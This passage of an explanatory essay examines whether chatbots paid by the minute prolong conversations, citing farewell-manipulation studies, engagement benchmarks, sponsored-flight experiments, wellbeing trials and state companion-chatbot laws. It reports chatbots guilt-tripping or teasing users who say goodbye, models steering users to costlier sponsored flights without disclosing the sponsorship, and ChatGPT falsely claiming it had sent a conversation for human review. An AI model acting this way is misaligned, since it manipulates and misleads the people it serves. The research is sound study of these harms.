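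Many users leave without saying goodbye, which limits how much a company can gain from tactics that respond to a goodbye. Across three sets of real conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 percent contained a farewell. If 12 percent of conversations contain one, using the most effective tactic after every farewell would lengthen the average conversation by only ten seconds. The most talkative users are more exposed to these tactics, since more than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye.

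Survey answers suggest that curiosity kept participants in the conversation after the chatbot hinted at one more thing, and that anger made people send more messages after any of the tactics. They didn't stay because they were having fun. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, 43 percent were polite about it and 15 percent objected. One participant reassured the needy version of the chatbot, "You have been more than enough".

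A second experiment found that the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the tactic doesn't depend on attachment. In a third, 1,137 people read a goodbye from an invented app and rated how likely they were to stop using it. Restraint and neediness put them off, but the "one more thing" message did not. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. If so, the most effective tactic hardly harms a company's reputation, though the clumsier ones do.

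These experiments probably overstate the effect on a regular user. The participants were being paid, hadn't chosen when to leave, and heard the line for the first time. Most people would wait politely if somebody had one more thing to say, but someone who hears that every night will probably stop asking what it is. People who say they would quit an imaginary app also might not cancel a real one.

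De Freitas and colleagues do not establish how the apps came to behave this way, and their figures give some reason to doubt that it was all deliberate. A company that had tested which replies to a goodbye kept users talking longest would rely on hinting at one more thing, yet the apps used "You're leaving already?" more than twice as often. Chai, whose developers had published a method for lengthening conversations, was the least manipulative of the five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have been possessive because their creators wanted them to be.

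The results also don't show which source of revenue is worst. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads at the time, and they had the two highest rates and the lowest of the five. Flourish differs from the others in several ways. It is a wellness app, its owner is a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras. Its results show that a companion can let people leave, but not which of those differences mattered.

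### Questions, memory and notifications

General assistants can behave like companion apps, at least with users who treat them as companions. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants were in relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Participants said their companions ended every turn with a follow-up question. When one man told Grok he felt better, it asked him to describe the feeling. ChatGPT told a student leaving for school that it wanted to hear that evening how the day had gone. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), about people using chatbots for mental health support, an interviewee complained that the system "won't let you have the last word".

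We can't tell from these interviews how often assistants do this in ordinary use. Chen and Hiniker recruited people on Reddit and similar sites and approached some who had posted about their relationships. Many people would also want a partner to ask about their day, so a question that keeps one user chatting can be welcome to another.

Questions can also shorten a conversation. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions before getting a reply made fewer follow-up requests, but they also checked the reply less carefully and accepted more mistakes. The drop in follow-up requests shows why counting questions is a poor way to detect padding. "Which city are you flying from?" saves time if the chatbot needs to know, while "Would you like to hear a little-known trick for cheap flights?" suggests that the chatbot left something out of its answer.

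Memory and notifications mostly affect whether people come back. One participant felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. Another was visiting her boyfriend when her AI companion sent messages asking where she was and why she was with somebody else. A company might add memory only to make a chatbot more useful, and users would still become attached. The jealous notifications are harder to explain innocently, although a general instruction to message inactive users in character alone might have produced them.

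### What developers say and what their models do

Small developers can be frank about their aims. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) quotes Minh Luong, who built the role-play site OpenCharacter, as saying the impetus is to "just maximise engagement". His average user spent about half an hour a day on the site, and the top 1 percent spent three to four hours.

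Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI, said "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible." His site allows ten free messages a day and sells subscriptions for $12.49 or $24.99 a month. If a user goes quiet for several days, an automated system sends an email based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Campo is limiting free conversations while encouraging attachment, and a flat fee gives him a reason to do both. He had nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in revenue, the equivalent of four to eight subscriptions.

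HereHaven, run by Dennis Colley, gives everyone unlimited messages but sends longer replies to those who pay, so length is part of what the customer is buying.

OpenAI promises not to optimise for time spent, and Anthropic objects to ads that would reward it, but these statements describe the companies' aims rather than how their models behave. The research on wordy replies suggests that a model can prolong conversations even if its developer never intended it to, so it is worth testing the models themselves.

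Researchers have started to test chatbots for behaviour that keeps users talking. *DarkBench* (2025), a test for manipulative behaviour in language models, has a category named "user retention", which includes attempts to befriend users so that they stay longer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *EUDAIMONIA*, around nine rules from their code for how a chatbot should treat people. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", meaning anything that extends the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. They gave 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT, to 26 models and had another model check the replies against the rules.

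| Model | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | around 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 (September 2026) | 13.8% |

The researchers chose messages that older models had handled badly, so these rates don't mean that GPT-6 Astra misbehaves in a fifth of its conversations. They are more useful for comparing models. xAI, which makes Grok, went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, so a developer can change this behaviour quickly. Anthropic's models did worse than OpenAI's newest one, although Anthropic refuses ads and OpenAI sells them. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer before replying made almost no difference.

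Each percentage covers all nine rules, so it is only a loose guide to whether a model prolongs conversations. The three rules that models broke most often were about admitting to being an AI, not replacing human relationships, and avoiding flattery. A model with a good overall score could still use hooks often. The results may also overstate how well the newest models perform, because the opening messages became public in May 2026. However, Huang and colleagues kept a second set of 229 longer conversations private, and Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on that set as well, failing 20.1 and 24.0 percent of checks.

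Tests of single replies can't cover everything a deployer adds to a chatbot. Huang and colleagues' code also has rules against excessive notifications and for letting users set time limits, but EUDAIMONIA doesn't test them. Campo's chatbot could therefore get a perfect score despite his emails.

### When the company's revenue conflicts with the user's interest

Most of these tests don't include a financial incentive. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added one by having 23 models act as the booking assistant for a travel site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the assistant to favour those airlines but didn't require it. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

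Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. When the user had already chosen a cheaper airline, the models often brought up the sponsored one anyway. They never misstated its price or flight time, but in about 65 percent of these cases they didn't disclose the sponsorship.

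One part of the study comes close to varying a tariff. The researchers told the models how wealthy the user was and whether the site would earn a commission of 1, 10 or 20 percent. They then fitted a formula in which the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight are

a + b × (cheap price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + g × commission in dollars.

Here a is the model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight. A positive b means the model is more reluctant to recommend the flight to poorer users, and a positive g means it recommends the flight more often when the company earns more. Most models had a positive b. The estimates of g were less consistent, and were zero or negative for six of the 22 models tested with reasoning. Some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have raised the rate. Still, the general suggestion to favour sponsors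 seems to have mattered more than the size of the commission.

When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, in many cases in over 90 percent of trials.

Another experiment tested behaviour closer to stalling. The models acted as study assistants that could promote paid homework services, and a user asked for help with a maths problem. A model serving only the sponsors would have sent the user to one of these services without solving the problem. Every model tried to solve it, though many added an advertisement afterwards. This suggests that models may be more likely to add something that benefits the company than to withhold what the user asked for.

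*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten downloadable models and two older ones from OpenAI. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 percent, and for the OpenAI models it fell from 53 percent to zero. Users who pay by the minute could similarly ask for a two-sentence answer with no closing question. This might not work as well, because a table puts the two prices side by side, whereas a short answer doesn't show what a longer one would have added.

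Maier and colleagues also found that small technical choices can change such results greatly. In their first attempt, the sponsored rate was 4.7 percent because the model that judged the replies kept running out of space before it gave a verdict. Both papers tested models older than the best ones on sale in December 2026, and the newer models may behave better or worse.

### A chatbot that knows the tariff

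Suppose the instructions for a voice companion include the sentence "Users pay $1.99 a minute." With no further guidance, the model could treat the price as a reason to be brief, as a considerate friend would on an expensive phone line, or as a sign that the company likes long calls.

An instruction to be warm and chatty is usually legitimate, because companies can decide what kind of product they sell and someone who picks a talkative character presumably wants to talk. An instruction to keep callers on the line for at least 15 minutes is more doubtful, because it sets a length without regard to what the caller needs. The model could follow it fairly harmlessly by suggesting another topic and accepting a refusal. It can't follow an instruction to hold back an answer until the tenth minute, or to ignore a goodbye, without working against the caller.

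One test is whether the instruction would still work if the user knew about it. A caller who learns that a character is chatty by design has lost nothing, but one who learns that it is delaying an answer to lengthen the call will hang up. Huang and colleagues have a compatible rule that an informed adult may waive the defaults, for instance by asking for role-play. The permission therefore has to come from the user. If a user asks for a clingy boyfriend who begs them to stay, the begging is part of the story. The model still has to recognise when the user really needs to leave, which may be difficult if they have been saying "I'm leaving" as part of the role-play.

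Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that changed only the tariff and measured how the model responded. Wu and colleagues varied the commission, but they also instructed the model to favour the sponsors, and the company was paid for a sale rather than for time. The results hint that a model would react less to the price per minute than to a request for longer calls, and that it would still answer the question. This is a guess, because the results come from tasks involving flights and homework.

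Researchers could run the missing experiment by giving a model the same 500 questions under four sets of instructions, identical except for one sentence. That sentence would say that users pay by the minute, that they pay a monthly fee, that the company earns a dollar per solved problem, or that the per-minute charge goes to charity. The charity version would show whether the model reacts to the company's profit or just to the mention of minutes. The researchers would compare how much the model says before it answers, how often it ends with a question, and what it does when the user says goodbye. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, the 2,000 first answers would cost about $40 if they averaged 500 tokens each, not counting any hidden reasoning.

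Even if telling the model about the tariff made no difference to its behaviour, the company could still have trained it beforehand to prolong conversations. Chai's scoring model made conversations longer although it learned only from what users did next.

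## Whether longer conversations leave users worse off

Sellers may want longer conversations, but so may users. Anyone who argues that per-minute pricing harms users therefore has to establish four premises:

1. The price gives the seller more money for a longer conversation.
2. The seller can make conversations longer.
3. The added time is worth less to the user than it costs in money and attention.
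4. The user doesn't correct this by leaving.

A per-minute price above the seller's cost rewards longer conversations, and the experiments on Chai and on farewells showed that a company can lengthen them. It is harder to say whether the added time is worth what users pay for it, in which case both sides gain, and whether users leave promptly when it isn't, in which case padding earns the seller nothing.

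These questions concern only the added minutes of a conversation. Suppose a caller would pay $200 for some advice, gets it in an hour at $1.99 a minute, and then spends ten more minutes on chatter. The hour costs $119.40 and the chatter $19.90. The caller still comes out about $60 ahead, would truthfully say the conversation was worthwhile, and may call again. Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that nobody padded the calls.

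### When impulse keeps the conversation going

People sometimes keep doing things they would rather stop. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's benefit. Applied to a chatbot, it works like this. Each message is worth v on average while the user still has something to gain, and takes up time worth W. After each message, the chance that the user still has something to gain is q. Separately, each message has a chance p of triggering an impulse to carry on, and the reflective self can end the conversation only when the impulse is absent. The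 expected number of messages is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

where the first term is the useful part and the second is the overrun. The user's expected net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The table shows the results for v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the useful part lasts ten messages on average.

| Chance that a message triggers the impulse (p) | Useful messages | Overrun | Total length | Net benefit |
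|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Above 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the reflective self foresees that the overrun will outweigh the benefit, so the user never opens the app. A company that measured only length would see steady improvement up to about 20 messages and then lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only the impulse varies, the setting that maximises length leaves the user with no net benefit.

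Conversations can also get longer because the product improves. If the useful part lasted 19 messages and there were no impulse, the net benefit would be 19. The company would see the same 19 messages as in the fourth row, where the benefit is 1. The company in the model wants its users to be happy, but it wrongly assumes that long sessions mean they are.

A visible charge should help, since people who dislike watching a meter tend to stop sooner. In the model, a price per message raises W. If W rises from 1 to 1.5, users stay away once they expect to overrun by more than 3.3 messages, rather than ten, so the seller can't exploit the impulse as far before losing them. But users in the model can protect themselves only by not starting, because the price doesn't affect the impulse. Real users can also stop partway through, and a chatbot usually needs a reply before it can continue, which gives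 them more chance to reconsider than a feed that keeps scrolling.

### When the answer might come at any moment

Even a user with perfect self-control may stay too long. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models a user who needs information to make a decision and can leave at any time. The provider knows what the user wants, chooses what information to give and when, and cares only about holding the user's attention.

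In the paper's main example, the user must choose between two actions that look equally good. In money terms, suppose the right choice gains $100, the wrong one loses $100, and each minute costs the user $2 in charges and lost time. The user can absorb information only at a limited rate, so a more reliable answer takes longer.

| | Best for the user | Best for the source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | 73% | 92% |
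| Average wait | 11 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Expected gain from the decision | $46 | $85 |
| Cost of waiting | $22 | $85 |
| Net benefit to the user | $24 | $0 |

The source gives a better answer than the user would have chosen to wait for, but takes nearly four times as long. On average, the user ends up no better off than if they had tossed a coin at the start.

The user stays because the answer arrives all at once, at an unpredictable moment. After half an hour without it, the user knows no more than at the beginning and the chance of getting it in the next minute is unchanged, so if it was reasonable to start waiting, it is reasonable to continue. Hébert and Zhong describe the resulting stream of information as mostly irrelevant, with an occasional item that settles the question. A voice adviser could produce something similar by asking about the caller's background at length before giving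 a verdict.

Hébert and Zhong argue that a source paid in money instead of attention would supply what the user wants, because users would pay most for that. Their argument holds when the price of the information is agreed in advance. With a fixed price per minute, however, revenue grows with attention, just as it does with advertising. A seller who could set any price, and convince callers that the answer would come quickly, would earn most by answering quickly and charging more per minute. The incentive to delay is therefore strongest when competition or a legal cap holds the price down, or when callers can't tell beforehand how quickly the answer will come.

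The burden of waiting may also change for the user during a call. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024) models an expert who wants only to prolong the user's engagement. It finds that when both sides start with the same beliefs, the expert's disclosure of information depends mainly on how the user's burden changes over time relative to the expert's gain. A seller who charges by the minute gains as much from the fortieth minute as from the first, but a tired caller may find the fortieth much more burdensome.

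The zero in the table depends on the strong assumptions that the chatbot company knows its users' preferences perfectly, which no company does, and that the user has no rival source to turn to. The result can reverse if information changes the user's mind only in small steps. When there are just two possibilities, as in the example, the user then gets the full benefit. A chatbot that gives its reasons as it goes along is less able to withhold a verdict than one that saves everything for the end.

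### Evidence from social media

Both models allow for heavy use that does people little good, but neither shows how common it is. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides the best-known estimate, attributing 31 percent of social-media use to self-control problems. If that share applied to someone who spends 100 minutes a day on these apps, they would spend 69 minutes with perfect self-control.

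Brookings' *Digital addiction* describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, in which Allcott and colleagues temporarily paid some participants to use social media less. These participants continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that their earlier use had been partly habit. The researchers also let people set limits on their own future screen time, which substantially reduced use. This suggests that some people had been spending more time than they intended.

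Participants also seemed to benefit. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* reports that they were less likely to lose sleep, procrastinate, or use their phones to distract themselves from anxiety. Participants reported these effects themselves, though, and knew the researchers were interested in overuse.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, June 2026) restates the case with policy implications. But the researchers did not observe the share directly. They calculated it with an economic model that attributes excess use to habit and weak self-control. In Hébert and Zhong's model, by contrast, a perfectly rational person can spend a long time on a platform and gain nothing. It is also unclear how far the estimate applies to chatbots.

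### Trials of chatbot use

The ideal experiment would give everyone the same chatbot and randomly assign some people to talk for ten minutes a day and others for thirty. In the following trials, researchers instead assigned a kind of chatbot, a conversation topic, or a period without AI, and participants largely decided how long to talk.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choosing.

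The engaging voice made people talk 42 percent longer, an average of 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text. At $1.99 a minute, the extra time would be worth about $100 per user over the four weeks. The voice doesn't appear to have made people worse off. In an analysis that adjusted for time spent, voice users finished slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage faded among those who talked longest. The adjustment makes the result harder to interpret, because the voice was one reason people talked longer.

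The trial's most quoted finding is that people who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a break-up in the second week could still make someone both lonelier and more talkative. Participants also used it only briefly, for an average of 5.32 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, far below the 80 to 120 reported for Character.AI.

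Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but it had no comparison group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes this gap and describes a trial in which some participants played word games instead. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among 183 people over 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

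*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) offers the strongest evidence that people can come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People also became sadder when conversations ended, especially with the warm versions.

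Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Another 45.2 percent both liked it more and wanted it more. Some of the participants who showed signs of dependency had used a cold version, and the warm versions added only about one case for every 23 people. The increase was larger, one in 11, for people who discussed emotional subjects with a warm version compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one. The categories are based on trends in questionnaire answers, so they aren't diagnoses. But a per-minute seller earns the same from each minute whether or not the customer enjoys it.

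After a month, the warm versions had neither improved nor harmed people's emotional or social health. People who had discussed emotional subjects had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This difference may exist only because the political conversations did people some good.

A chatbot may also affect how people feel about their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 1,364 participants in which people discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those whose chatbot agreed with them rated their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one, but spent just as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried an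 agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. A seller that gave people the chatbot they preferred could therefore unintentionally make them slightly less satisfied with their friends.

In the newest trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Their mood and working hours didn't change. They were still less lonely two weeks after the trial.

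This is evidence that using AI can make people lonelier, but it is little evidence against long conversations in particular. People who had been spending more minutes a day on AI did not benefit more from stopping, whereas people who had used ChatGPT for more months did. Most participants used it mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. If asking other people for help explains the effect, a 30-second exchange with AI about a recipe may displace a conversation with a sister as much as a ten-minute exchange would.

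The result has weaknesses. The study included only people who had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so it left out those who valued it more. About 14 percent of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26 percent of the one-day group, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

Only observational research has followed users for much longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The link might also exist because people whose social lives were already getting worse kept using the app. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey.

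### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots can make people feel better for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion every day for a week were less lonely after the conversations than before, and the chatbot helped more than people had predicted. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a combined analysis of 32 randomised trials, which found short-term relief from depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials followed people for no more than eight weeks, so a lasting benefit could have gone unnoticed.

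A well-designed product may leave users better off. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of the wellbeing app Flourish among students. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but it fell faster among students with the app, who also felt more positive. Flourish is also the only app in the farewell study that never tried to stop users from leaving, so a company can apparently help people without prolonging their conversations.

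Interview findings are more favourable than those of most of the trials. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants consistently linked continued use to having more control over their lives. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells a chatbot, and a study of daily users leaves out people who had given up in disappointment.

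The trials may underestimate how much paying customers benefit, because researchers assign chatbots to people who didn't ask for one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. Nearly everyone who pays for a companion has chosen it. But people who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it in future, including those who had originally wanted a human, so customers' later choices partly reflect their earlier use of the product.

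### When very long conversations go wrong

A few extremely long conversations have done serious harm. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

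When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT told him it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no means of doing. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who sent him instructions for changing the name the chatbot called him. Brooks eventually left, but only after he had been harmed. A million words take about 111 hours to read aloud at 150 words a minute, and a company charging $1.99 a minute would have collected more than $13,000 for that time.

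One case can't show whether a long conversation made the chatbot worse or whether a person in trouble kept talking. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. The study took real conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions or other psychological harm, and had newer models write the next reply at many points, first with less of the earlier conversation and then with more. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, and 41.1 percent of the time when given 350 more of the earlier messages.

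Another 100 messages raised the share of replies that encouraged delusions by about 4 percentage points, and the share that encouraged a personal relationship by about 6. These increases remained after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already given such replies. The messages came from conversations that had gone badly, so the results don't show that long conversations about ordinary topics would have the same effect. Another AI model classified the replies, and it agreed with human judges about 78 percent of the time.

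Some newer models did much better. GPT-5.4 encouraged delusions in 15.6 percent of its replies, compared with 50.3 percent for GPT-4o, the model used in most of the original conversations. But newer versions weren't always safer, and none of the models tested was among the best on sale in December 2026. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusional language built up over repeated exchanges, but that adjusting the chatbot's replies as the risk rose could reduce this language.

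Most models don't seem to become much less reliable over an ordinary conversation of moderate length. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested whether models still respected earlier instructions and facts as a conversation went on. After 12 turns, six of the seven models did so at least 88 percent of the time, little changed from the third turn. The seventh, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 64 to 54 percent. But 12 turns may take only a few minutes, so the test is weak evidence about conversations that last all evening.

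### Four users

The argument against long conversations is weakest for a learner who needs an hour. A tutor who stopped after 40 minutes would do her more harm than one who continued for 65. Hébert and Zhong apply their model to a teacher who wants to hold the attention of a student who cares only about passing a test. The teacher keeps the student working until the student is indifferent between continuing and stopping, but the extra time goes into material that the test covers. The student learns it better than she would have chosen to, and may be glad of that later. But she gains nothing when a tutor repeats itself or praises every answer at length, and she can't tell from her test result how much of the hour was spent that way.

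Whether long conversations leave a lonely person who enjoys them worse off depends heavily on the price. An hour every evening costs $3,582 in a 30-day month at $1.99 a minute, $216 at 12 cents, and perhaps $10 by subscription. A month of these conversations could easily be worth $10 to someone but not $3,582. Hébert and Zhong subtract any enjoyment when they count the user's lost time, so their argument about delay doesn't apply while the talk is pleasant enough to justify the price and the lost evening. The trials suggest that the pleasure may fade while the wish to continue remains. Companion apps can also make it harder to stop. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) describes how apps that sell their own currency leave users with small unspent balances, which encourage them to come back and buy more.

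A caller in crisis may need a long conversation and may be in danger if it ends. Other users can avoid padding by leaving, but leaving could be the worst outcome for this caller, and a visible charge might make them hang up too soon. The seller has a reason to prolong the call, since its revenue stops when it passes the caller to a crisis line or a relative. Moore and colleagues' results also suggest that a chatbot may respond less safely after hundreds of messages. A rule that simply favoured shorter conversations would not help this caller, who needs to reach a person who can take over.

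A customer who wants a refund knows that extra minutes bring no benefit, but stays on the call because leaving means giving up the money. If the refund is $20 and the customer values time at $20 an hour, it is worth waiting up to an hour. The business might gain from the delay even though it pays for the call. At six cents a minute, ten minutes of stalling costs the business 60 cents, so stalling saves money if it makes more than 3 percent of customers give up a $20 refund. Per-minute pricing helps the customer here, because stalling would cost the business even less if the voice supplier charged a flat fee.

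### Buying company by the minute

People pay for plenty of entertainment that leaves no lasting benefit. Few people would ask whether an evening at the cinema made the audience less lonely a month later, and it seems patronising to ask this of someone who pays for an hour with an AI companion. Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their relationships with AI had been good for them. One said his companion had helped him through the end of a close friendship. Another preferred the AI to a former therapist because "I just wanted someone to listen".

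This objection defeats the claim that long conversations with companions are bad in themselves. The usual reply is that people regret the time or become dependent. Regret is a serious reason for concern when it is the user's own, as it was for people who chose to limit themselves in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. But Allcott and colleagues estimated that most social-media use did not come from self-control problems, and most participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial did not show the dependency pattern. Dependence and benefit can also occur together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research identifying a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more trouble controlling their use. Some of them might well choose the same life again after thinking it over.

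The comparison with entertainment also has limits. A cinema charges a known price for a film of fixed length. A pool hall charges by the hour, but it doesn't control how long a game lasts. An AI companion can notice when a customer is about to leave and then bring up a new subject, and the company that runs it charges for the extra time. An adult who agrees to pay for company hasn't agreed to pay for the time added when the companion ignores a goodbye.

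## Rules and contract terms that weaken the incentive

Padding a conversation harms the user only if the seller earns more from longer conversations, the seller can lengthen them, the extra time is worth less to the user than it costs, and the user stays anyway. A rule or contract term can target any of these conditions.

| What the remedy changes | Example | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| The tariff | A cap on the bill | The seller's gain from an extra minute |
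| The chatbot's conduct | A ban on pleading with users who want to leave | The seller's means of lengthening the conversation |
| The user's information | A running total of the charge | The user's staying without noticing the cost |
| The seller's liability | Damages for a user who comes to harm | The seller's freedom to ignore what the extra time does to the user |

American states have mostly regulated conduct, backed by liability and some required notices. They have left tariffs almost entirely alone.

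### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 1, 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to software and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Ten add protections for minors, and California and New York have since enacted stricter ones. The table covers these and the laws of Washington and Oregon.

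| Law | Applies from | Who is protected | Break reminders | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Known minors, and minors using chatbots aimed at them | None, but an hourly notice that the chatbot isn't human | Private lawsuits under the state's consumer-protection act |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | At least every three hours | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
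| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 1, 2027 | Under-18s | "Usage reminders" at no set interval, plus time limits | Up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for intent, or a lawsuit for actual damages |
| New York S9051B | January 1, 2027 | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | None | Up to $25,000 per violation |

Washington's law deals most directly with prolonging conversations. The governor signed it on March 24, 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). When users are minors, companies must take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that cause a chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user", according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). Examples include excessive praise meant to "prolong use", feigned loneliness when the user wants to leave,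 and remarks that discourage breaks.

Oregon's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* forbids giving minors rewards or affirmations for the purpose of "maximizing the time" they spend with an AI companion. This nearly bans companies from acting on the incentive to prolong conversations, but enforcing it requires proving the purpose. A company that trained its chatbot on what users did next, as Chai did, could reply that it was trying to make conversations more enjoyable. Oregon also forbids answering a goodbye with simulated distress or an attempt to make the user feel guilty.

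California's law contains the most concrete limits. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits minors by default to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Also by default, notifications are off and the chatbot doesn't carry memories between conversations, with some exceptions. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Companies must also try to prevent chatbots from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the minor return often, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context".

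The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery, emotional appeals, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and the use of personal information from an earlier session. Optimising for engagement is also on the list, but only where it overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could therefore train a homework helper to keep a 15-year-old talking, provided the helper had none of the other eleven features.

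### What the bans would and wouldn't stop

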